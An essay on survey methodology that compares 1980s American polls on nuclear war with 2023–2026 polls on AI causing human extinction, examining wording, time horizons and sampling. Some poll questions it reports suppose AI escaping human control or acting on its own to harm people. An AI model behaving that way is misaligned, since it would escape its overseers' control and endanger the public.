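# Polls on nuclear war in the 1980s and polls on AI extinction in the 2020s compared

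## The two waves of polling

Since the Second World War, American pollsters have regularly asked about two catastrophes that could kill most of the people answering, nuclear war and human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). They asked about nuclear war, or about a world war that most people assumed would be nuclear, from the 1940s to the early 1960s and again through the 1980s. Large polls on extinction from AI began in 2023.

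In April 1982, 48 percent of Americans thought the United States was likely to become involved in a nuclear war within ten years, and 45 percent thought it unlikely, according to Moore's 1998 report for the polling firm Gallup, *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion*. In April 2023 the online pollster YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about AI, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned that it would cause the end of the human race. The 48 and 46 percent figures are nearly the same, but Gallup asked what people thought would happen, while YouGov asked how worried they were.

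People compare the two sets of polls because both ask about an unprecedented catastrophe, which left respondents with no past cases to count. The United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities in 1945, but no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, and nothing has ever ended the human race. The nuclear polls are also useful because the ten years that Gallup asked about in 1982 ended long ago, so the outcome is known. The two risks have also appeared in the same poll. YouGov's second AI poll, also in April 2023, listed both AI and nuclear weapons among nine possible causes of human extinction.

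### Why pollsters asked about nuclear war

In 1944, before the public knew about the atomic bomb, polling organizations were already asking Americans whether they expected another big war. Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, counted some 200 occasions since then on which they had asked. They usually asked whether the United States would fight in another world war within a given number of years. Mueller, a political scientist, treated the answers as a measure of how tense the public thought the world was, and expectations of war rose and fell with the crises of the Cold War.

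Pollsters began asking about the bomb right after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies. In 1951, two years after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, Gallup asked Americans how safe they would feel in their own city or community in an "atomic war", and half said unsafe.

Pollsters had plenty of reason to keep asking over the next decade. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984), a historian's account of how nuclear fear faded, begins with the hydrogen bombs, intercontinental missiles and school air-raid drills that had frightened people. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of the bomb tests, turned up in wheat and milk in 1959. The Kennedy administration distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet.

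Fiske notes that the number of nuclear surveys rose and fell with public interest, which researchers had measured by counting magazine articles on the subject. The same applies to the AI polls, since pollsters ask about what is already in the news. An archive therefore holds more polls from the years when people were worried, and an average over all of them would lean towards those years.

### What "world war" meant to respondents

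Many poll questions asked about "world war" rather than nuclear war. Fiske, citing Kramer and others (1983), reports that since 1946 between 63 and 79 percent of Americans had believed that any later major war would necessarily be nuclear. Most respondents would therefore have understood a question about the next world war as a question about nuclear war.

Respondents distinguished a world war from a smaller one. Mueller notes that before 1950 pollsters often asked only about "another war", which everyone presumably took to mean a war like the one that had recently ended. Korea and then Vietnam changed people's idea of what a war could be. In spring 1976 the National Opinion Research Center asked half of a sample whether they expected the United States to fight in a "war" within ten years, and the other half whether they expected a "world war". Fifty-seven percent of the first half expected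 a war, and 43 percent of the second half expected a world war.

The world-war series is a fair substitute for a series on nuclear war, though its figures are probably somewhat too high. Depending on the year, between about a fifth and a little over a third of the public did not assume that a major war would be nuclear. Some of these people presumably expected a world war, but it's impossible to tell how many from the percentages alone.

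### Why the question almost vanished after 1963

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Mueller found that pollsters asked the war question only a few times after that year. They were already asking it less often in 1962, so there are almost no readings for the Cuban missile crisis that October. He remarked that anyone who works with old surveys depends on the polling agencies' "whims".

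Public concern had also faded. Boyer reports that 64 percent of Americans in 1959 named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16 percent, and soon afterwards the issue dropped off the list.

Boyer mostly rejects the comforting explanation that fear faded because the danger had shrunk. The United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, and both sides kept building better weapons. But he allows that the decline in fear had some rational basis. Fear depends on how likely people think the weapons are to be used, as well as on the size of the arsenals, and relations between Washington and Moscow had improved.

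Boyer's other reasons have less to do with risk. Underground tests produced no fallout scares and nothing to show on television. Officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and medical wonders, and this hopeful image of the atom partly displaced the frightening one. A small circle of experts came to dominate nuclear strategy, and their acronyms kept everyone else out. The Vietnam War absorbed the protest movement's energy, though he thinks the young radicals of the 1960s had begun to drift away from the nuclear issue before the war escalated. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* gives a similar account, with the treaty, Vietnam and détente (the easing of American-Soviet relations) as the main causes.

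All of this explains why the public stopped talking about the subject. It probably also explains why pollsters stopped asking about it, since a polling firm has little reason to ask about something its clients no longer discuss.

### Why it came back around 1980

Détente broke down in the late 1970s. The superpowers backed opposite sides in conflicts in Africa and Central America, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the US Senate never ratified SALT II, that year's treaty on long-range weapons. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a missile that could reach all of western Europe, and NATO responded by deploying American Pershing II and cruise missiles from 1983. *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* records a "tremendous surge" in public support for defence spending after the invasion of Afghanistan, but by 1982 that support had fallen back to its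 1978 level.

By then a protest movement was growing. Peace Magazine credits two causes besides the revived Cold War: radioactive contamination from nuclear power plants had renewed nuclear fears, and the end of the Vietnam War had freed peace groups to take up the bomb again. The movement's demand came from Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher who launched the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign in 1980. She wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the campaign won over nearly all the peace groups, then mainstream churches, professional bodies and unions, and the freeze eventually became part of the Democratic Party's presidential platform. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* attributes the campaign's rapid growth to frustration at the lack of progress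 in arms control talks.

Pollsters returned to the subject in the 1980s, and their questions now named nuclear war. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, collected 44 questions from 1980 to 1991 on whether a nuclear war was likely or inevitable. Seven date from 1983, and four of those are from November or December, around the broadcast of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack that drew 100 million viewers.

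This time pollsters still asked the question occasionally after the tension eased. Gallup asked it in 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, and YouGov (2025) again asked Americans about the chances of a nuclear war within ten years.

### How AI extinction became a polling subject

AI had no such series of polls. Researchers had argued for decades about whether machines more capable than people might escape human control, but pollsters rarely asked about it. That changed after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that millions of people were soon using. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter, an open letter that called on laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it by the time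 YouGov asked about it in a poll a few days later.

That first large YouGov poll asked about the likelihood that AI would overtake human intelligence, then about a six-month pause, and finally about extinction. The pause question quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics in the press and on social media objected that respondents read this warning just before answering the extinction question, which was the one that made the headlines. YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on April 7–11 without that lead-in and found almost the same level of concern. Another firm, Conjointly, asked the same question and got similar results.

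At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, released the 2023 extinction-risk statement, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did much to make the subject respectable, but it cannot explain the concern YouGov had found about seven weeks earlier. The pause letter might explain part of that concern.

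Since then, other polling firms, universities and advocacy groups have asked about AI extinction in their own wordings, and these polls have continued through autumn 2026. The record still covers only about three and a half years, whereas Mueller had more than three decades of war questions, most of them from a period of about twenty years.

### The terms of the trade

An *expectation question* asks whether an event is likely or will happen, as Gallup's did in 1982. A *concern question* asks how worried the respondent is about an event, as YouGov's question about AI does. Powell quotes another concern question, in which *Time* magazine's pollsters repeatedly asked between 1983 and 1985 whether the possibility of nuclear war was something that "worries you personally" a lot, a little or not at all. Someone can think an event unlikely and still worry about it a lot, so the two kinds of percentage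 aren't directly comparable.

A *stated probability* is the chance, from 0 to 100, that a respondent gives an event. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, a paper on whether fear of war discourages saving, cites a Gallup result based on stated probabilities from the end of 1983, the share of Americans who put the chance of a world war in the next ten years at 50 percent or higher. The period a question covers is its *time horizon*, in this case ten years. The questions in Mueller's collection have horizons from six months to fifty years, and some use the phrase "in your lifetime". YouGov's 2023 question about concern over AI has no stated time horizon.

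For a *probability sample* the pollster draws people at random from the whole population, as Gallup did for its 1998 telephone poll of 1,007 adults. An *opt-in panel* is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, and the pollster weights their answers to resemble the population. For its second AI poll, YouGov drew a random sample from a large government survey, picked members of its own panel to match it, and then weighted the answers by age, education, past vote and several other traits. Weighting can correct for the traits it includes, but not reliably for others. YouGov didn't weight by how much people use AI, and frequent users in its poll were more concerned about extinction than people who never used AI. If heavy users are also more likely to join online panels, which is plausible, the poll would overstate the public's concern.

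A *split-sample experiment* gives random halves (or thirds) of a sample different wordings, so that any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the wording. YouGov tested three versions of its pause question this way. Support for a pause was 57 percent with the bare question, 61 percent when the question quoted the letter, and 60 percent when it quoted both the letter and its critics, so the wording hardly mattered. It mattered more in 1976, when adding "world" before "war" lowered the result by 14 points.

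## How the questions were worded

Three American polls on the risk of AI wiping out humanity, taken between mid-September and mid-October 2026, were worded differently and produced results from 33 to 73 percent. In a poll that the London firm Public First ran for the news outlet Politico, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026, gives the breakdown). Two weeks later, in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked in October, only 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

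Opinion may have shifted during those four weeks, but hardly by 40 points. The public hadn't become optimistic about AI either. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who thought so at 64 percent on October 8. ABC's pollsters used a panel recruited as a probability sample, which may account for some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the wording.

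The nuclear polls of the early 1980s disagreed in a similar way. Late in 1981, TIME found that 63 percent of Americans saw a real chance of a nuclear war breaking out somewhere in the world within five years. A few months later, Gallup found that 48 percent thought the United States was likely to get into one within ten years. The longer period should have produced the higher figure, but TIME's question was easier to say yes to, because a "real chance" can be well below even odds and a war between any two countries would count. Gallup's 1998 poll suggests that which countries are involved matters a lot. Moore reported that most Americans then expected other countries to use nuclear weapons against each other within ten years, but only 37 percent thought it likely that the United States would be involved in a nuclear war.

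The wording varies further in earlier AI polls. De Gent's *Majority of Americans Believe AI Threatens Humanity’s Future, Poll Finds* (2023) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll about a threat to civilization. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) lists the statements about AI that they rated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers worry about AI models that harm people on their own initiative. Quoted words in the table come from the questions or from published accounts of them.

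| Poll | Date and sample | What people were asked about | Answers behind the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | Late 1981, Americans | A nuclear war somewhere in the world in the next five years | "a real chance" | 63% |
| Gallup, in Moore | April 1982, Americans | The United States becoming involved in a nuclear war within ten years | Likely | 48% (45% unlikely) |
| YouGov, first poll | April 2023, 20,810 adults | "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Very or somewhat concerned | 19% + 27% = 46% |
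| YouGov, second poll | April 2023, 1,000 adult citizens | AI ending the human race, among nine possible causes | At least somewhat likely | 44% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in De Gent | May 2023, 4,415 adults | Whether AI could threaten civilization | Yes | 61% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, in Android Central | 23–27 October 2025, 1,770 adults | "AI will destroy humanity" | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | "almost certain", "significant", moderate | 17% + 20% + 26% = 63% |
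| CBS News | September 2026, Americans | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Worried | Most |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026, adults | Future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very or somewhat concerned | 38% + 35% = 73% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October 2026, 2,545 adults | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | "high risk" | 33% |

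### Which answers make the headline

Politico reported that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. It got that figure by adding up three answers, and the largest group, 26 percent, had chosen a moderate risk. Counting only "significant" and "almost certain" would have given 37 percent, close to ABC's 33. The two polls probably found similar opinions but divided them at different points.

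Other outlets changed the figure's meaning again when they repeated it. Common Dreams reported in its headline that 63 percent "fear" that AI could end humanity, although Politico's pollsters had asked how big the risk was. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) said more than half believe AI "could wipe out humanity", a description that fits anyone who sees any risk at all.

Small words in a question also matter. Quinnipiac asked about future AI systems that could potentially threaten human survival. To be concerned, a respondent only has to think that some later system might become dangerous. "Could" has the same effect in the Reuters/Ipsos question. The Yahoo statement, "AI will destroy humanity", is not hedged, but respondents could give a hedged answer by calling it "somewhat likely".

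The questions also cover different outcomes, from AI harming people to civilization collapsing to humans going extinct, and the lesser outcomes could happen without the greater ones. Of the questions in the table, CBS's is the easiest to satisfy, because a single fatal accident caused by an AI model acting on its own would be enough. ABC's is among the hardest, because it requires a "high risk" of extinction specifically. ABC also asked about several other risks of AI. Seventy-three percent of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. People who had already expressed these concerns may have felt less need to use the extinction question to express a general dislike of AI.

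### Mueller's comparisons from the Cold War

Mueller combined war questions into one series if they asked, in nearly the same words, whether people expected another world war within a stated number of years. He allowed small variations, such as "major war" or "all-out war with Russia", and a conditional version, which asked whether a world war, if one came, was likely to come within that period.

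Mueller also looked at questions that pollsters had asked in pairs. Some pollsters asked about ten years, then asked the people who said no about 25 years. Others followed up with the people who said yes, asking them about five years. These sequences produced much the same answers as asking about each period directly, so he kept them.

Bigger changes in wording spoiled the comparison. In the mid-1940s the Roper Poll asked whether there would "probably be another big war" in the next 25 to 30 years or whether there was "a fairly good chance to avoid it". Fewer people said they expected war in answer to this question than to the usual one, which asked about the next ten years. The longer period should have raised the figure, since it includes those ten years. Offering "a fairly good chance to avoid it" as an answer must have lowered the figure by more than the longer period raised it.

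Roper's two answers, that war would probably come and that there was a fairly good chance of avoiding it, could both be true. Someone who put the chance of war at 60 percent could agree with both, since a 40 percent chance of avoiding it might seem fairly good. Such a person had to pick one, and many evidently picked the hopeful one.

In late 1959 Gallup tried another format. It gave people a list of events and asked which ones they thought would have happened within 20 years. Fewer people picked "atomic war between Russia and America" than expected a world war within *five* years on the usual question. The list item also described a narrower event than a world war, but most Americans assumed that a major war would be nuclear, so the list format probably made more of the difference.

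When a poll asks people to choose from a list, anyone who skips an item counts as not expecting it. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Fifty-five percent chose nuclear war and 34 percent chose climate change. When YouGov had people rate the causes one at a time in 2023, 70 percent called nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. People rating items one at a time can say yes to all of them, and one in ten respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes.

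The wording of a question can change which groups look optimistic, as well as the overall result, because a hopeful option appeals to some groups more than others. In the mid-1950s the National Opinion Research Center asked people who didn't expect a war within two years whether war with Russia could be avoided entirely. Well-educated respondents were especially likely to say it could. But Mueller found that they were about as fatalistic as everyone else on long-range questions without this option.

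Mueller concluded that the polls could not show precisely how many Americans believed a world war was imminent, because an equally sensible question could have produced a very different number. But he thought a rise or fall in the answers meant something as long as the wording stayed the same.

His evidence for this varies in quality. The Roper and Gallup comparisons use separate polls, so some of the difference could come from the samples or the dates. The 1976 experiment with "war" and "world war" doesn't have this problem, because each wording went to half of the same sample. Gallup also split its sample in a 1998 poll. When it asked half the sample whether the countries with nuclear weapons seriously threatened US national security, 41 percent said yes. When it asked the other half the same about the chances for world peace, 66 percent did. These are different questions, since a war between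 India and Pakistan would end world peace without necessarily endangering the United States. But a news story could easily report either result as the share of Americans who feel threatened by nuclear weapons.

Mueller's rule makes it hard to find a trend in the AI polls. In April 2023, 44 percent told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, and in October 2025, 53 percent said it was likely that AI would destroy humanity. The difference of nine points can't be read as a rise, because in 2023 people rated AI alongside asteroids, pandemics and alien invasion, while in 2025 they rated one of several statements about what AI would be able to do. It would be just as wrong to infer a collapse from a poll of May and June 2026 in which 27 percent of registered voters called extinction because of AI likely (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't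 care*).

Quinnipiac's March and September 2026 polls are easier to compare, though the question was milder. In September, 53 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

### The trouble with "how concerned"

Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were, as YouGov had in 2023. Critics pointed out that year that YouGov's question can be read in two ways. Respondents may report how worried they are about AI ending the human race, given how likely they think it is, or how bad it would be if it happened. Nearly everyone thinks human extinction would be very bad, so under the second reading, someone who puts the chance close to zero can honestly answer "very concerned". People also try to guess what a pollster wants to know, and some may answer that they are concerned because they want to show that they take the subject seriously.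 One of the critics expected these effects to raise the share of concerned answers only slightly.

YouGov's second poll allows a rough check of whether people considered likelihood when they said how concerned they were, because it asked about both for nine causes of extinction. The answers suggest that they did. 66 percent were at least somewhat concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons and only 25 percent about extinction from an alien invasion, though either would leave nobody alive. For AI the two measures were almost equal, with 46 percent concerned and 44 percent who thought extinction likely.

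Sixty-two percent thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about it. Perhaps some believers don't dread the end of the world, or see no point in worrying about something nobody can prevent.

In the same poll, before mentioning any particular cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. Anyone concerned about nuclear extinction ought to be concerned about extinction, so at least 23 percent of respondents expressed concern about nuclear extinction without having expressed it about extinction in general. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a specific event as more probable than a broader event that includes it. A named cause is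 easier to picture, and mentioning one seems to make people more concerned.

Naming AI probably has some of this effect too, though the evidence is weaker. The 46 percent for AI was only three points above the 43 percent for extinction in general. When YouGov asked in a separate survey about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, 41 percent were concerned. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI, but a five-point gap between surveys taken at different times could have other causes.

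Quinnipiac's figures suggest that many people may answer questions about AI and human survival according to how they feel about AI in general. In its March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, as reported by Texas Scorecard (2026), 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI. In its September poll, 73 percent were concerned about AI and human survival. The difference is surprisingly small, given how much more serious the second concern is. But the September poll followed a summer of warnings about rogue AI agents, so part of the 73 percent may be a reaction to the news.

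The 73 percent who were concerned about human survival may also include people who were thinking of a terrorist using an AI model rather than AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent said autonomous AI agents doing so.

A split-sample experiment on the extinction question would show how much each of these features matters. Researchers have randomly assigned different wordings to AI specialists, but comparable tests on the general public are hard to find. YouGov's randomized test in April 2023 covered only the proposed pause in AI development.

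YouGov changed several things at once between its two polls on extinction. In the second, it moved the pause question, added eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people call extinction by AI "impossible" before asking the rest how concerned they were. Ten percent called it impossible. Concern hardly changed, but the revisions could have had opposite effects that cancelled out. The "impossible" option may have lowered the figure, and mentioning so many other causes may have raised it.

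### Agreeing with a statement

Pollsters also asked people whether they agreed with the 2023 extinction-risk statement. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating AI, 70 percent of voters did.

Agreement with the statement is weak evidence that someone expects extinction, since a person who puts the risk at one in a thousand could still want governments to work on it. The statement also places AI next to pandemics and nuclear war, which most people already take seriously, and it doesn't mention what the effort would cost or what other problems would have to wait. It's a reasonable way to measure support for a policy, but a bad way to find out how many people fear extinction. The institute's poll also reported that 76 percent believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 86 percent believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophic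 event. These high figures are unsurprising, because both questions asked what AI "could" do and the second asked about a catastrophe that might be far smaller than extinction.

Pollsters have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. People asked how likely a statement is may similarly tend to call it likely. In the Yahoo poll, 61 percent called it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, yet 63 percent called it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. The two figures add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of respondents called both statements likely.

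At least 14 percent of the whole sample said both that AI was likely to destroy humanity and that it would likely never surpass human intelligence. The two statements could both be true, because people might lose control of machines no cleverer than they are. A respondent unsure which future to expect might also call both "somewhat likely", meaning only that neither would be a surprise. If many people did this, the 53 percent who called it likely that AI would destroy humanity include some who don't expect it.

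### "Fairly unlikely" and an even split

Differences in wording also help explain an apparent contradiction in the polls on nuclear war. Fiske wrote in her 1986 review that people thought nuclear war fairly unlikely, but in 1982 Gallup had found the public almost evenly divided on whether one was likely within ten years.

Gallup's result was less alarming than it sounds, because about 7 percent gave neither answer, so fewer than half the public called a nuclear war likely. The question also didn't measure how strongly people leaned. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that half the public put the chance of nuclear war at 60 percent and the other half at 10 percent. Gallup would have found an even split, but the average stated probability would have been 35 percent, which can reasonably be called "fairly unlikely."

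Gallup's scale from 0 to 100 for the chance of a world war let respondents answer 10 or 40 instead of just "unlikely". Economists who used Gallup's war surveys tended to discard this detail. The American savings paper cites the share who answered 50 or higher, which reduces the scale to two categories. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), which compared twenty industrial countries over 1981–84, used the fraction of each population that thought a world war was likely.

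Fiske was summarizing dozens of studies, while Gallup's result came from one question. Pollsters had asked about different time periods and offered different answer choices, and Mueller's comparisons show that such changes can affect the results considerably. Fiske was also describing a typical view, whereas Gallup was counting how many people fell on each side of a cutoff. These differences probably explain most of the disagreement, though April 1982 was also a tense time to ask.

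None of the AI polls in the table asked respondents for a numerical probability, so the 26 percent who told Public First that AI posed a moderate risk may have had in mind a 5 percent chance or a 40 percent chance.

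## How the time horizon changes the answer

Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year should put the chance at about 10 percent over ten years, 40 percent over fifty and 63 percent over a century. If a pollster asks whether the catastrophe is likely, this person should say no for the ten years and yes for the century, even though their opinion of the risk is the same.

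The sums work like this. If the yearly chance is h, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − h)^T. The chance that the catastrophe happens at some point within T years is whatever is left over:

1 − (1 − h)^T

The formula assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which people needn't believe. But even someone who thinks the danger varies from year to year can't coherently give a lower chance for a longer period.

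### War expectations from six months to 25 years

The Cold War polls are a good test of this because they asked about many different periods. Mueller fitted an equation to 160 polls from 1947 to 1963, with a separate coefficient for each period. The equation's baseline, for half a year, is 15.4 percent. Adding a period's coefficient to the baseline gives the average percentage of people who expected a world war within that period. The last column of the table shows what the formula predicts if one treats the 25 percent for two years as a probability.

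| Period | Average share expecting a world war | Chance implied by 25% over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 15% | 7% |
| One year | 22% | 13% |
| Two years | 25% | 25% |
| Five years | 39% | 51% |
| Ten years | 62% | 76% |
| 25 years | 72% | 97% |
| Lifetime | 63% | Depends on age |

People clearly took the time period into account, since more than twice as many expected a war within ten years as within two. But the averages start too high and rise too slowly. If they are treated as probabilities, the half-year average would mean a 28 percent chance of war each year, and the 25-year average only about 5 percent.

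The share of people who expect a war can rise sharply over a longer time horizon even if nobody is confused, because a share of people isn't a probability. Suppose everyone put the chance of war at 10 percent a year, which makes 41 percent over five years and 65 percent over ten. If people say they expect a war when they think it more likely than not, the share expecting one would jump from zero to 100 percent, with everyone's estimate of the yearly risk unchanged.

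In reality people disagreed, so the share rose gradually. If "I expect a war" means that war is more likely than not, and people thought every year equally dangerous, those who expected a war within two years must have put the yearly chance at 29 percent or more. Those who thought war unlikely even within 25 years must have put it below 3 percent. A public divided like this could produce all the averages in the table, except perhaps the lifetime one, even if every respondent was consistent.

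Pollsters also asked about different time horizons in different years. During the Korean War, when fear was at its height, they often asked about the next ten years but never about the next 25. This makes the ten-year average too high compared with the 25-year one. Mueller's second equation accounts for the Korean War and for how tense international relations were before each poll, which widens the gap between ten and 25 years from 10 points to 15.

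The oddest result in the table is that fewer people expected a war in their lifetime than within 25 years, even though many adults could expect to live longer than that. The second equation also reduces this gap, from nine points in the simple averages to four. And an elderly respondent could reasonably expect a war within 25 years but not within their lifetime.

Comparing answers within a single poll avoids the problem of different years. In November 1950, as China was entering the Korean War, the National Opinion Research Center asked about both two years and ten. Among people interviewed on November 24–27, 37 percent expected a world war within two years and 73 percent within ten. A probability of 37 percent over two years would grow to 90 percent over ten, so these answers fall short of the formula by about as much as the averages do. Answers also varied with education, mostly for the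 shorter periods.

### Lifetimes and dates in the 1980s

Some researchers in the 1980s asked people to estimate the probability of nuclear war instead of answering yes or no. Fiske reports two local surveys that asked about the respondents' lifetimes. People in Pittsburgh put the chance at one third on average, and people in Chicago put it at one half.

Applying the formula makes more sense here because these are stated probabilities, though an average over many people won't follow it exactly. If a typical respondent expected to live another 40 years, a one-third chance over a lifetime is about 1 percent a year, or 10 percent over ten years. A one-half chance is about 16 percent over ten years. Both fit Fiske's conclusion that people thought nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years. The lifetime figures sound more frightening mostly because they cover a longer period.

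Other pollsters asked whether a war would ever come, and asked those who said yes when they expected it. The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear War Poll* put these questions to 182 undergraduates in 1981, and 39 percent expected a nuclear war in their lifetime. About half of that group, or 19 percent of all the students, expected it within ten years, and another 16 percent of all the students expected it in ten to 25 years. Harvard undergraduates aren't representative of the American public, but a national poll at the end of the decade found something similar.

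In July 1989 a telephone poll of 1,163 adults found that 49 percent expected another world war at some point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *49% of Americans Expect New War, Poll Says*. Of those, 6 percent thought it likely within five years, a further 29 percent within ten and another 26 percent within twenty. As cumulative shares of the whole sample, that is 3 percent within five years, 17 percent within ten and 30 percent within twenty. The same poll could therefore have supported a headline that half of Americans expected a world war or that five in six did not expect one in the next decade.

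The 17 percent is far below the 48 percent who told Gallup in 1982 that a nuclear war was likely within ten years. The enormous improvement in relations with the Soviet Union by 1989 must explain a lot of the difference. The question format may also have contributed. People who thought war was bound to come eventually could tell Gallup so only by calling it likely within ten years. In 1989 they could first say yes and then say it was a few decades away.

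### Nuclear war within three years or by 2100

Recent polls on the likelihood of nuclear war have used very different time horizons. In Verasight's *Nuclear war within three years seems unlikely to half of Americans*, a survey of 1,000 adults in October 2024, 32 percent called a nuclear war likely in the next three years, 50 percent called it unlikely and 19 percent didn't know. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Say Nuclear War Likely This Century* (2017) asked likely voters about the period up to 2100. That period was more than 25 times as long, but the share who answered "likely" was less than twice as high, at 57 percent.

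The answers to the two polls may be similar partly because Russia invaded Ukraine between them. Verasight would probably have found less fear in 2017. The two firms also sampled different populations. Even so, it's hard to see how the answers could be so close if people took both time periods literally, unless opinion had changed a great deal in seven years.

The 57 percent figure also reflects much less alarm than Gallup's 48 percent in 1982, although it is higher. A person can think nuclear war likely by 2100 while putting the yearly chance below 1 percent, or under 10 percent over a decade.

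### AI extinction with a time limit

The think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans about AI extinction with two time limits. It surveyed 2,444 adults from an opt-in panel in April 2023, about two weeks after YouGov's second poll. Nine percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22 percent thought so for fifty years. Even the fifty-year share was only half the 44 percent that YouGov had found without a time limit.

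Rethink Priorities pointed out that YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. That's probably part of the explanation, but the answer options also differed. YouGov's 44 percent consisted of 17 percent who said "very likely" and 27 percent who said "somewhat likely". Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" below "moderately likely", so some people who would have told YouGov "somewhat likely" may have chosen "slightly likely" instead.

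In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked another 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the average to 26 percent. The most common answer was around 1 percent, and 13 percent said there was no chance. If the danger were the same every year, the median answer would mean about a 2 percent chance over ten years.

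These surveys asked different people about the next ten years and about 2100, so they can't show whether individuals adjust their estimates to fit the period. *Public opinion about existential risk* asked the same people about several periods, though it covered extinction from any cause. In July 2018, before ChatGPT, it asked 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for the chance that humans would die out within 50, 100 and 500 years. The three questions came in random order.

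| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Formula, starting from 8% | 8% | 15% | 57% |
| Median answer | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Formula, starting from 1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Share answering 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |

On every measure, the answers were higher for longer periods. The averages almost exactly matched the formula for a century but fell far below it for 500 years. The medians rose faster than the formula predicts.

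I wouldn't read much into either mismatch. A third of respondents entered zero for 50 years, and many were probably rounding down a small number, which would make the starting median too low. The averages don't have to follow the formula even if everyone is consistent, because a person who says 90 percent for 50 years has little room to go higher. Estimates of very small probabilities are also unreliable. *Public opinion about existential risk* mentions two earlier samples, each of more than 200 people, that answered an identically worded question about the next 50 years. The median was 1 percent in one sample and 0.00001 percent in the other.

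*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports survey estimates for several dates, though they concern whether AI systems will have subjective experience, roughly meaning feelings or awareness. The public's median estimate was 5 percent for current systems, 30 percent by 2034 and 60 percent by 2100. If the yearly chance implied by the first two estimates stayed constant, the total would reach about 90 percent by 2100. So here, too, people added less for the later decades than a constant yearly chance would.

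The survey instead asked some respondents to name the year by which the chance would reach a given level. The public's median year for a 90 percent chance was 2075, while those asked about 2100 had put the chance by then at only 60 percent. The paper's overall test found no significant difference between the two formats. But people who had to name a year couldn't answer "never", which probably made their dates too early.

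### Why "someday" isn't ten years

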